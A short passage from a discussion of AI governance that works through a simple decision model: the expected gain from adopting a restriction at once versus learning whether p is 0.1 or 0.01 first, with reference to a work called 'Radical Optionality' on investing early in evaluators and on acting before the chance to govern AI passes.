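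Finally, the government in the model decides once, without learning anything first. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01. Adopting the restriction immediately gains 0.00075 on average. A government that first found out which figure was right, and adopted the restriction only if *p* was 0.1, would gain twice as much on average, ignoring the cost of finding out. This favours the early investment that *Radical Optionality* recommends, because a government without skilled evaluators is unlikely to learn the answer in time. But *Radical Optionality* also warns that the chance to govern AI may pass while officials are still gathering information. If the chance of losing the ability to impose the restriction by waiting were more than half, the government would do better to act at once, even though the restriction might turn out to be unnecessary.
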